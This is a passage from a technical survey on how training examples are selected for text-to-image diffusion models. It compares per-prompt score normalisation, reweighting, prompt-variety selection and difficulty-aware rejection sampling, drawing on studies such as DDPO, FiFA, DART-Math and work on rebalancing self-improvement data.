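$$A(c,x) = s(c,x) - \bar{s}(c)$$

Here $\bar{s}(c)$ is the average score of the prompt's images. It contains the same offset as $s(c,x)$, so the offset cancels. One can then rank images from all prompts together by $A$, which measures how far an image scores above the average for its prompt.

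In the invented example, this gives the two groups' scores the same distribution, so each group supplies half of the top 500. The selected images would have an average original score of about +3.6, slightly below the +3.9 from global selection. This method lowers the average score much less than keeping one image for every prompt does, because it can leave out prompts that have no exceptional image. It balances the kinds of prompt but doesn't cover more individual prompts, since 500 images still come from at most 500 prompts.

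Subtraction removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the offsets. If all the images for a prompt are terrible, one that is merely poor can have a very high $A$. The scores alone aren't enough to tell this case from a prompt with good images and a low offset.

The average is also hard to estimate from a few images. A high-scoring image raises its own prompt's average, so an image from a prompt with only two can't be far above that average. With a cut-off of 3.3, which selects about the top 0.05%, an image from a two-image prompt is about 200 times less likely to pass than one from a prompt with 17. Comparing each image with the average of the prompt's other images reverses the bias, making the image from the two-image prompt about 14 times more likely to pass. Requiring a minimum number of images per prompt would help but would exclude rare prompts.

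Reinforcement learning for image models already uses this kind of correction. DDPO, the method introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), generates images, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. It keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the rewards for each prompt and trains on

$$\hat{r}(c,x) = \frac{r(c,x) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

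*PRDP* (2024), which proposes an alternative to DDPO, reports that DDPO became unstable without per-prompt reward normalisation even with only 45 training prompts. With 100,000 prompts, each appeared only about five times during training, too few to estimate its mean reward well. DDPO instead used the average over all 512 prompts in a round, and the paper suggests this may be why it fails at that scale. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes training on millions of prompts and also normalises over each batch, because keeping statistics for every prompt would be impractical. Subtracting a batch average shifts every image's reward by the same amount, so differences between prompts remain.

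A smaller comparison gave a similar result. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) tested three versions of DDPO. The one with a running average for each prompt was the most stable, but it improved only modestly on the original model.

These results are about stability, and they don't show that subtracting the average improves coverage. A prompt offset $b(c)$ doesn't change which model is best in reinforcement learning, and it drops out of the average update too:

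$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[b(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] = b(c)\,\nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x \mid c)\,dx = 0$$

The integral is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the offset only makes individual updates noisier. But when selecting from a fixed pool, the offset changes which images the model imitates, so subtracting the average should matter more for coverage there than in DDPO.

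### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, on recorded episodes without letting it try anything new. A simple approach is to imitate the episodes with the highest total reward, called the return. But a robot that starts next to its goal can get a high return while moving badly, and one that starts far away may get a low return despite moving well. The return $G$ of an episode can be split into two parts:

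$$G = V(s_0) + A$$

The value $V(s_0)$ is the expected return from the starting state $s_0$, and the advantage $A$ is the episode's actual return $G$ minus that value. Selecting episodes by $G$ favours lucky starting states, just as global selection favours easy prompts. BAIL, which imitates the best recorded actions, instead compares each return with the highest returns expected from the same state. Hong et al. (2023), in their work on trajectory weighting, give more weight to episodes whose returns were high for their starting state.

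Dong and colleagues cite theory from this field to explain why a fixed dataset limits a model. The model can match the best behaviour only if the data include every situation and action that behaviour would involve. For image models, this would mean having good images for every kind of prompt, and reweighting cannot supply missing ones.

Offline reinforcement learning also suggests a way to handle prompts with few images. Few starting states occur often enough for a reliable average, so researchers train a network to predict $V$ from the state, using information from similar states. A network could likewise predict a prompt's average score from its text, even for a prompt with a single image. However, its errors would become new offsets, and similar prompts would probably share them.

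### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, generates several answers to each question and normalises their rewards much as DDPO does. The Dr. GRPO paper of 2025 argues that dividing by the rewards' standard deviation creates a new difficulty bias.

The effect is easiest to see with a pass/fail reward. If the model passes with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting the mean leaves an average update of $\nabla p$, which simply raises the pass rate. Division changes it to

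$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A prompt with a pass rate of 5% or 95% then has 2.3 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 50%, and at 1% or 99% it has five times the weight. This bias may be welcome for very hard prompts, but it favours very easy ones just as much. Prompts whose outputs all pass or all fail contribute nothing with or without the division.

With preference scores, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between similar images. Suppose the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 and its best image leads the average by 0.2, while another prompt has a standard deviation of 1 and a lead of 1.5. The first lead becomes 2 and the second stays at 1.5, although according to the scorer, people would notice the second difference far more often. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025), another reinforcement learning paper on image models, gives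 a formula that divides by the variance instead. Taken literally, this turns the leads into 20 and 1.5.

Preference data justify subtracting a prompt's mean score more than they justify division. Comparisons within a prompt can't determine that prompt's offset, so subtracting the mean removes only an unreliable part of the score. Division discards information about score differences within a prompt, which these comparisons do determine.

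Dividing by the standard deviation can, however, help balance a small selected set. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 for hard prompts and 1 for easy ones, subtracting only the mean gives hard prompts over 99% of the top 0.05%. Also dividing by the standard deviation gives each group half. Someone who wants a balanced set may therefore accept the distortion, preferably with a lower limit on the standard deviation so that near-identical images don't rank highest.

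### Giving rarely selected prompts more weight

It is also possible to leave the selection alone and correct for it in training. If $\pi(c)$ is the probability that an image for prompt $c$ passes the cut-off, each selected image gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{1}{\pi(c)}$$

By Bayes' rule, a prompt's share of the selected images is proportional to $p(c)\,\pi(c)$. Multiplying by $w(c)$ leaves $p(c)$, the prompt's share of the original pool. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some groups are less likely to respond. On average, the weights restore the pool's mix of prompts, including any surplus of popular ones, which would need a separate correction.

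The trouble is that a few images get enormous weights. If a prompt has $n$ independent images and $k$ of them pass, its weighted count divided by $n$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{k}{n\,\pi(c)}\right) = \frac{1-\pi(c)}{n\,\pi(c)}$$

The variance is 0.06 for 17 images that each have a 50% chance of passing, but around 2,800 for a hard prompt in the invented example, where about 0.002% of images pass. Almost all such prompts have no selected images, and the occasional prompt with one gets a weight large enough to represent thousands of others.

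Across the whole selection, the ten or so images from hard prompts would each count as much as 47 images from easy ones. The 500 weighted images would estimate an average only about as precisely as 41 equally weighted ones. If Diffusion-DRO drew training images in proportion to these weights, half of its 409,600 draws would go to those ten images, or about 20,000 draws each instead of 820. The model would probably memorise them. Limiting the weights would reduce this risk but bring back the skew.

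Reweighting can't recover a prompt with no selected image, because any weight times zero examples is zero. The formula is correct on average only because other runs of the random selection would sometimes select an image for that prompt, but a model trains on one run. One also can't estimate $\pi(c)$ from the prompt's own images, because the observed pass rate is zero.

Estimating $\pi$ for groups of similar prompts would be more practical. Selected images for some two-object prompts could then represent other two-object prompts that had none selected. This works only if the model transfers what it learns within the group, and a group with no selected images would still be unrepresented.

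### Making prompt variety part of the selection

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build variety into the choice of data itself. Their method, FiFA, selects preference pairs for Diffusion-DPO. It is meant to maximise this total over the selected set $S$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{(c,\,x^w,\,x^l)\,\in\, S}\big[\,|s(c,x^w) - s(c,x^l)| + \alpha\, q(c)\,\big] + \gamma\, H(S)$$

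The absolute difference between the two images' scores is the margin, and a large margin suggests a clear preference. The quality $q(c)$ is GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of the prompt, and the entropy $H(S)$ is larger when the selected prompts are more spread out in meaning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ weight quality and variety.

Offsets cancel in the margin, so FiFA can compare margins from different prompts without the scale problem of global selection. But large margins can still be concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. When Yang and colleagues selected by margin alone, the entropy of the words in the prompts, a measure of their variety, fell from 8.05 to 7.18. Adding the variety term at the strongest setting they list raised it to 7.56, still below the full dataset. A measure of variety in meaning rose from 0.56 to 0.63 even with margins alone, and reached 0.74 with the variety term.

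Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so FiFA gives every pair its own score and keeps the top K:

$$\tilde{f} = |s(c,x^w) - s(c,x^l)| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log \|e(c) - e_k(c)\|$$

Here $e(c)$ is a vector representing the prompt's meaning, and $e_k(c)$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all prompts in the dataset. A prompt unlike the others gets a bonus. Each prompt is limited to five pairs to prevent heavy repetition. This limit doubles if there are too few pairs to reach K.

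This shortcut rewards unusual prompts, which isn't quite the same as making the selection varied, because the bonus depends on the whole dataset and ignores what has already been selected. If thousands of users asked for a specific number of objects, their prompts would be close together and each would get a small bonus, even if none had been selected. The selection could therefore still lack a common kind of hard prompt.

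The quality rating deals with difficulty more directly, because its instructions penalise prompts that are too easy or too hard. "A man with a hat" got 3 out of 10 and a request for the text "smile" got 4, while a long description of a teddy bear and a sunken steam train got 8. These ratings seem to reward detail, and they don't measure how often an image model fails. Older image models often misspell text, so the request for "smile" may have been harder for them than its rating suggests.

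FiFA selected 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 with about 2,000 different prompts, roughly 3.4% of the dataset's prompts. This is at least four times Diffusion-DRO's coverage. The table shows mean PickScores for the original models and for the same models after Diffusion-DPO training on either all pairs or FiFA's selection. PartiPrompts is a set of 1,630 test prompts with varied compositions.

| Model and test prompts | Original | All pairs | FiFA |
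|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 20.82 | 21.19 | 21.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PartiPrompts | 21.43 | 21.68 | 22.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 benchmark | 20.79 | 21.23 | 21.84 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 22.23 | 22.73 | 22.76 |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | 22.56 | 22.96 | 22.97 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 benchmark | 22.71 | 23.10 | 23.17 |

For SDXL, training with FiFA gave nearly the same preference scores as training on all pairs, but took 18 GPU hours instead of about 1,760. The difference was larger in human evaluation. Three annotators compared images for each of 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, and they preferred the FiFA model's images 54.8% of the time and those of the model trained on all pairs 37.0%. FiFA also led by 15 points on how well the image matched the text, a difference the preference scores might have missed.

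The improvement was less general when Yang and colleagues used HPSv2 to select pairs from HPSv2's own dataset. SDXL's HPSv2 scores rose on all three sets of test prompts, but its PickScores fell slightly below the original model's. The comparisons with full training also involve different learning rates and batch sizes, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gain.

Variety seems to have contributed little to the average scores. Yang and colleagues report that selecting for prompt quality or variety alone had no specific impact, while leaving out the margin reduced performance significantly. Combining all three gave the best result, slightly better than the margin alone. Their main evidence for variety is a set of sample images of raccoons in different artistic styles. The model trained with variety selection handled "Vincent van Gogh" and "abstract cubism" better. It is quite possible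 that variety helps on unusual prompts without changing the average much, but they don't report results by prompt difficulty.

### Which corrections researchers have tried on image models

Researchers have used most of these corrections with image models, though usually for reasons other than the balance between easy and hard prompts.

| Correction | Use with image models |
|---|---|
| Best image for each prompt | Dong and colleagues, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
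| Separate cut-off for each prompt | A baseline in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* |
| Limit per prompt | Yang and colleagues, as part of FiFA |
| Mean and standard deviation for each prompt | DDPO and later reinforcement learning methods |
| Weight of 1/π(c) | None of the image-model papers discussed here |
| Variety of prompts | Yang and colleagues, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL |

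Dong and colleagues ran RAFT on ten one-word prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog", at a resolution of 256 × 256, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally performs poorly. They kept the top 5% of images by aesthetic score. The images improved both for these prompts and for words outside the training set. Training took about 8 minutes, compared with 415 for DDPO. All the training prompts were simple, so the experiment shows that the procedure works on an image model but not that it helps with hard prompts.

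The per-prompt cut-off in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a corrected version of Diffusion-DRO's selection. The paper's sparse form of reward-weighted training uses only the images whose rewards reach a set percentile for their own prompt, so a prompt with low scores keeps the same fraction of its images as one with high scores.

Yang and colleagues also compared FiFA with keeping the pairs whose winning images score highest, a rule much like global selection. FiFA reached a higher PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. This is evidence against choosing by absolute score, at least for Diffusion-DPO, which needs a clear difference between two images. A model that only imitates good images doesn't need that difference, so the same rule might do better in Diffusion-DRO.

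## Obtaining good examples for hard prompts

A prompt whose images are all bad needs a new example. Most of the evidence on how to get one comes from mathematics, where a program can check each answer against a known solution.

### The hard problems missing from MetaMathQA

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much rejection sampling had skewed MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset. They examined the part in which GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems whose difficulty people have graded from 1 to 5. This kind of rejection sampling makes the same number of attempts at every problem and keeps the correct ones.

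Level 5, the hardest, had the most problems, but 51.1% of them had no new solution, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions. The table shows the share of MATH problems with at least one correct solution in three datasets. Tong and colleagues made two of the datasets, one with ordinary rejection sampling and one with their own method, DART.

| Level | MetaMathQA | Ordinary rejection sampling | DART |
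|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| All | 82.8% | 84.9% | 99.6% |

MetaMathQA's coverage is 82.8% overall but lower at level 5. The skew was weaker on GSM8K, whose school problems are easy enough for a model to solve most of them within a few attempts.

### Giving hard problems more attempts

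DART makes more attempts at the problems that the generating model often gets wrong. It measures difficulty by the fail rate:

$$f(c) = \frac{\text{wrong responses to } c}{\text{all responses to } c}$$

Tong and colleagues tried two rules for how many correct responses to collect per problem. The Uniform rule sets the number at 40 for every problem. The Prop2Diff rule makes it proportional to each problem's fail rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.

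Collecting $k$ correct responses to a problem takes $k/p$ attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The number of attempts therefore rises steeply as the pass rate falls, and most steeply under Prop2Diff, which also requires more correct responses for harder problems.

| Pass rate | Uniform: correct responses | Uniform: average attempts | Prop2Diff: correct responses | Prop2Diff: average attempts |
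|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 44 | 19 | 21 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 96 | 192 |
| 5% | 40 | 800 | 182 | 3,650 |
| 1% | 40 | 4,000 | 190 | 19,000 |

Limiting the attempts per problem keeps the program from running forever on a problem that the model can't solve or that has a wrong reference answer. When a problem reaches the limit, the program keeps whatever correct responses it has. With a limit of 2,048 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 1% would end up with about 20 correct responses instead of 40.

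The method works only if the generating model can occasionally solve the hard problems. Tong and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained for mathematics. On a sample of 500 MATH test problems, it found correct answers to 90% within little more than 100 attempts per problem, and to over 99% with enough attempts.

### Results with equally large datasets

Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models on about 590,000 examples from each method. The same model generated all the responses, so the datasets differed mainly in how many responses each problem had. Each cell lists the percent accuracy after ordinary rejection sampling, Uniform, and Prop2Diff, in that order.

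| Fine-tuned model | Average of six tests | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 / 37.4 / 38.8 | 38.7 / 43.5 / 45.5 | 82.3 / 82.6 / 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 / 38.7 / 39.7 | 39.7 / 45.3 / 46.6 | 81.7 / 82.5 / 81.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 / 49.2 / 49.4 | 53.0 / 52.9 / 53.6 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 86.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 / 49.1 / 49.3 | 53.1 / 54.9 / 56.1 | 90.3 / 90.4 / 89.6 |

The skew held back the two weaker models on hard problems. Prop2Diff raised their accuracy by about 7 points on MATH and by 5 to 10 points on three other difficult tests. But it lowered accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems by 0.6 to 1.4 points for all four models. Uniform avoided that loss but gained less on MATH.

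The average improved by only about one point for the two stronger models. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems, so they would gain more from new problems than from new solutions to old ones. A skewed dataset may therefore do little harm to a model that was trained on difficult material elsewhere.

To separate coverage from quantity, Tong and colleagues also took the ordinary data and made sure that every problem had at least one correct response. This didn't significantly improve results on MATH. But the same guarantee raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points when applied to a small Prop2Diff dataset, in which some easy problems would otherwise have had no response. One example was apparently enough for an easy problem but not for a hard one. If image models behave similarly, keeping only the best image for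 each prompt would ensure that every prompt has an example, but wouldn't teach the model much about the hard prompts.

### What the extra attempts cost

Uniform reached the target for over 90% of problems with a limit of 2,048 attempts per problem. This took about 5 million attempts in total, or roughly 9 for each example in the final dataset. Prop2Diff needed a limit of about 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to do the same, or roughly 26 per example.

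The actual experiments used far more attempts, about 150 million, equivalent to 160 days of computing on one NVIDIA A100 graphics card. Tong and colleagues wanted over 95% of the problems to reach their target, and they collected up to 192 correct responses for every problem before applying either rule. They expect 85% or 90% would work nearly as well, but they didn't test this. They also point out that one dataset can be used for many models, so the computation doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

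### How the skew grows when training repeats

Some methods repeat the whole process: a model generates solutions and trains on the correct ones, and the improved model generates the data for the next round. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, did this for five rounds with models that answer questions about pictures.

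They used 7,183 mathematics questions with diagrams and sorted them into five levels by how often Qwen2-VL-7B solved them in 64 attempts. The original questions were spread fairly evenly over the levels. In the data that the model generated for itself, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent. (The same figure of 51.1% in MetaMathQA is a coincidence, and it measures something else, the share of the hardest problems without any solution.)

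Over the rounds, questions that the model always answered correctly took up a growing share of the training data, displacing questions that it answered correctly only a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, a sociological term for the rich getting richer. The model's responses to the hardest questions, which most need long reasoning, also shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens (pieces of words). These responses were the longest after one round and the shortest after five.

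More attempts per question didn't prevent this. After one round, a model trained with 16 attempts per question scored 3.89 points higher than one trained with four, but after five rounds it scored 0.39 points lower.

The skew doesn't have to grow. Each question's share of the data depends on its pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, so once the easy questions reach 100%, any progress on hard ones makes the data more balanced. In these experiments, progress on the hard questions was evidently too slow to stop the skew from growing. Diffusion-DRO avoids this feedback because it selects its images only once, from the output of other generators. The feedback would arise if someone used the fine-tuned model to make the next pool and selected again.

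### Four ways to rebalance the data

Guo and colleagues tested four corrections. Let $K$ be the number of attempts per question and $k$ the number of correct responses among them.

- Threshold clipping keeps at most four correct responses per question and drops the rest at random, much like the cap in ReST-EM.
- Repeat-based padding copies a question's correct responses until it has $K$ of them. A question with two correct responses out of eight has each one repeated four times.
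- Adaptive-weighted resampling makes $K-k$ further attempts at each question, so questions with more failures get more new attempts.
- Guided resampling cuts a correct response into four steps and lets the model continue from different points in it. This produces new solutions to questions with few correct ones.

Only adaptive-weighted resampling can recover a question that has no correct response, because the other three methods start from existing correct responses. Its effect is limited, though. For a question with a 5% pass rate and eight attempts, it raises the chance of at least one correct response from 34% to 56% and the expected number of correct responses from 0.4 to 0.8. For a question with a 90% pass rate, the expected number rises from 7.2 to 7.9.

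The table shows the average accuracy on three test sets after the last round. Before any of this training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31.18 and InternVL2.5-4B 41.66.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, K = 8 | Qwen2-VL-7B, K = 16 | InternVL2.5-4B, K = 8 | InternVL2.5-4B, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| Threshold clipping | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
| Repeat-based padding | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
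| Adaptive-weighted resampling | 42.47 | 41.96 | 49.11 | 49.08 |
| Guided resampling | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

Rebalancing beat the ordinary method in 14 of 16 comparisons. Padding and guided resampling gained about 1.7 points on average over the four settings, adaptive-weighted resampling 0.6 and clipping 0.3. Most of the individual differences are small. The test sets have 797, 788 and 1,740 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.9 points. The results are better evidence that rebalancing helps in general than they are for any ranking of the four strategies.

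### Why repeating old examples helps

Repeat-based padding did best for Qwen2-VL-7B with eight attempts, although it adds no new solutions. This suggests that part of the harm arose because the model's existing correct solutions to hard questions counted for too little in the average loss.

Padding is a form of weighting by $1/\pi(c)$. If $k$ of $K$ attempts at a question are correct, each correct response appears $K/k$ times, which is 1 divided by the question's observed pass rate. With eight attempts, no response can appear more than eight times, so padding avoids the huge weights that would make this correction useless for Diffusion-DRO's top 500.

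Extra training could also explain the result. Padding enlarges the training set, since every question with a correct response now supplies $K$ examples. Guo and colleagues always trained for one pass over the data, so the padded model got more updates as well as a better balance. A fair comparison would give the ordinary method the same number of updates.

Repetition also has limits, because it can't help questions that have no correct response to copy. With 16 attempts, it raised the hardest level's share of Qwen2-VL-7B's data from 1.5% to 6.6% and lowered the easiest level's from 51.1% to 24.8%. Every question with a correct response has equal weight after padding, so if the levels are about equally large, the hardest level had roughly a quarter as many questions with a correct response as the easiest.

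Too many copies can hurt performance. When Guo and colleagues pooled 80 attempts per question from five rounds, padding lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average from 41.33 to 39.00, which they suspect was due to excessive repetition. InternVL2.5-4B, with 40 pooled attempts, still gained from padding. Leaving out the questions that the model always answers correctly wasn't a good substitute. It gave Qwen2-VL-7B an average of 41.27, slightly below the ordinary method.

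### Hints for problems that the model can't solve

If a model almost never solves a problem, researchers can make the task easier while generating the data. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) gave language models a hint on every mathematics problem that they solved less than half the time. Each model wrote a solution using the hint, then was trained on that solution paired with the original problem, without the hint.

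They tried four kinds of hint: the final answer, a complete reference solution, comments from a stronger model on a failed attempt, and the opening steps of a reference solution. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on three sets of test problems from the same sources as the training problems.

| Method | Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 attempts per problem | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.87 |
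| Up to 128 attempts at hard problems | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.55 |
| Final answer as a hint | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.71 |
| Complete solution as a hint | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.14 |
| Comments from a stronger model | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.34 |
| Opening steps as a hint | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.64 |

Hints produced correct answers to more problems than brute force did, with about a quarter of the attempts. But for three of the four models, the method that covered the fewest problems of the four had the highest accuracy. Ding and colleagues found that a model given the complete solution tends to skip steps, so its answer can be correct but a poor example to imitate. A model given only the opening steps has to work out the rest.

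An image model could also get hints, such as a more detailed version of the prompt or a sketch of where each object belongs. Training would then pair the finished image with the original prompt. Qwen-Image did best on GenEval 2 after a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail, so hints of this kind probably produce more correct images. The studies discussed here don't test whether the model would learn to manage without them.

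### How far extra draws get an image model

DART's approach can work for images only if the generator satisfies hard prompts at least occasionally. An early test with Diffusion-DPO compared repeated draws from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one image from the DPO-trained version. On 500 prompts, the original model needed a median of seven draws to beat the trained model's PickScore, but for 16% of the prompts, even 100 draws were not enough. For SDXL, the median was three draws, and 100 were not enough for 7% of the prompts. But a higher PickScore doesn't mean that an image satisfies its prompt.

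*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared how often a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to pass GenEval's automatic check produced correct images. The 398 test prompts were new but followed GenEval's wording. For the four fifths of prompts that did not ask for a position, a person found a correct image among the original model's first three about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For the prompts that did ask for a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

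Given 128 draws per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original didn't, and the original solved three that the trained model didn't. With 1,024 draws, the original model solved half of those 20. A prompt with no success in 128 draws most likely has a pass rate below about 2%, so these prompts need many draws but are often solvable.

Generating the images would take a moderate amount of computing. Bhatnagar generated about 258,000 images in roughly 100 hours on an A100. At that speed, generating 2,048 images for each of 500 prompts would take about 400 hours, a tenth of what Tong and colleagues used for DART-Math. Checking a million images reliably would be harder.

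### Why errors in checking matter most for hard prompts

Suppose the generator satisfies a prompt with probability $p$, and an automatic checker accepts a share $a$ of the correct images and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted images that are really correct is then

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

If a checker accepts 90% of correct images and 2% of wrong ones, about 98% of the accepted images are correct at a pass rate of 50%, 70% at a pass rate of 5%, and only 31% at a pass rate of 1%. For a prompt that the generator never satisfies, the Uniform rule would still find its 40 "correct" images after about 2,000 draws, and all of them would be wrong.

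Ordinary rejection sampling makes the same errors, but they do little damage because it keeps few examples from hard prompts. Rules that give hard prompts equal or greater weight also give these errors more weight. This can happen in mathematics too, when a model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning or guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question. Tong and colleagues don't distinguish such answers from correctly reasoned ones, and Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation. The problem is smaller in mathematics than in image generation, because a wrong solution rarely reaches the right number by chance, while a picture of four pigs is easy to mistake for one of three.

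Bhatnagar's results show that different checkers can disagree. One vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) picked the best of 16 images from the original model. A detector-based judge scored these images well below the trained model's, a judge based on another vision-language model found no gap, and people saw a gap of about 6 points. The vision-language judge resembled the model that picked the images and accepted more of its mistakes. Requiring images to pass both judges worked better, at least on the test images in general. People checked 50 images that had passed both and found all of them correct. The error rate could well be higher among images that pass after hundreds of draws for a hard prompt.

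Preference scorers are even less suitable because they don't give a pass-or-fail verdict. Computing a fail rate from PickScore would require choosing a cut-off. A single cut-off for all prompts would make a prompt with a low offset seem hard even if its images were good. A separate cut-off for each prompt, such as one that passes the top 5% of its images, would give every prompt the same 95% fail rate. DART's rules therefore carry over to images only with a checker whose verdict means the same thing for every prompt.

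### New prompts for a model's weaknesses

The nearest counterpart to DART for images, *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* by Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), uses such a checker. The team worked with BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before generating an image. They wrote about 50 prompts in each of five categories where models often fail, including counting, relative positions and written text, aiming for prompts that fail about half the time. A language model expanded these to about 3,500 prompts, and BAGEL generated 100 images for each.

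They then compared six scores on these images. PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP Score and the Aesthetic Score varied little and did not distinguish good images from bad ones for the same prompt. The only one that did was the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. This is a serious concern for Diffusion-DRO, because if PickScore can't identify which of 100 images has the right number of objects, generating more images or ranking them within each prompt won't help it select a correct one.

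Training on all the images, each weighted by $e^{5r}$ where $r$ is its normalised score, raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.83. The score for positions rose from 0.50 to 0.61, and for giving two objects the right colours from 0.62 to 0.72. Training on the same data without weights reached only 0.79, so most of the gain came from the weighting. Keeping only images above a threshold did worse than weighting on every reported benchmark.

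Chen and colleagues also found that their targeted prompts worked better than general image captions or prompts modelled on a benchmark. This supports including prompts that are hard for the model in a training set, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the prompt sets also differed in subject and style.

How hard the prompts should be depends on the model's progress. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that favours prompts whose rewards vary most. With a pass/fail reward, these are the prompts the model satisfies about half the time. In a test on counting, training concentrated on prompts with 3 or 4 objects before step 1,100 and on prompts with 9 or 10 after step 2,300. *APT* (2026) includes a variant in which a language model writes new training prompts only for the image model's recurring failures.

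### Photographs as expert examples

A photograph with an accurate caption is a correct example even if a model would rarely produce it. The difficulty of photographing five boats, for instance, doesn't depend on how well a model can generate them. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested real images as demonstrations, training on them with the Diffusion-DRO loss.

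The dataset began with 25,096 professional photographs, and the dull-looking ones were removed. An older model then repainted the most eye-catching part of a copy of each remaining photograph, usually making it worse. Training had two stages. Diffusion-DRO's loss moved the model towards the photographs, and Diffusion-DPO taught it to prefer each photograph to its repainted copy.

Training on 512 pairs raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's mean PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts from 20.65 to 21.04, about the same as Diffusion-DPO achieved with 851,000 pairs. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, its score rose from 62.84 to 64.38, compared with 63.90 for Diffusion-DPO. In a user study with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, participants preferred the new model to the original on 73% of the anime prompts, so the benefit isn't confined to photographic styles, though only 15 anime prompts were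 tested.

Generated images did at least as well as real ones by most of these measures. Chen and colleagues got a PickScore of 21.26 when they applied the same procedure to generated images from Pick-a-Pic v2, and 21.57 with popular images from an AI art website. PickScore was trained on people's choices between generated images, which may give such images an advantage. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that replacing generated images with photographs would by itself produce a better model.

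It also doesn't test whether photographs help with hard prompts, because the selection had the same flaw as Diffusion-DRO's. Of the 4,041 pairs left after filtering, Chen and colleagues kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScores, regardless of caption. This selection, about one pair in eight, is much less strict than Diffusion-DRO's, but it still favours captions with high offsets. A selection for coverage would take a fixed number of photographs for each kind of difficulty, such as exact counts or objects in stated positions, and use the score only to choose within each kind. Examples of imaginary subjects, such as a dragon on a couch, would still have to come from artists or a generator.

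## Learning from the examples that were not selected

Diffusion-DRO trains on 500 text-image pairs and does not use the other million or so in Pick-a-Pic v2. In Appendix G, Wu and colleagues propose including non-expert data, which they expect to help in sparse or underrepresented regions. They also propose replacing the split into preferred and not preferred images with ranked lists, which they expect to make training finer-grained and more stable. They don't give a loss function for either proposal, and only the first is about coverage.

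Non-expert images aren't necessarily bad, since they include the image ranked 501st, just below the cutoff. Many came from newer generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so some may well be better than anything the model being trained would produce for the same prompt.

### Pairs work at any score

A preference pair can contribute to training even if both of its images score low. Suppose a scorer gives two pictures of a cat 24 and 23, and two pictures of pigs jumping over a sheep 19 and 18. A cut-off of 22 removes both pig pictures. In DPO the two pairs are equivalent, because both have a one-point gap and any offset shared by a prompt's images cancels in the loss.

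The gradient of the DPO loss shows how much each pair counts:

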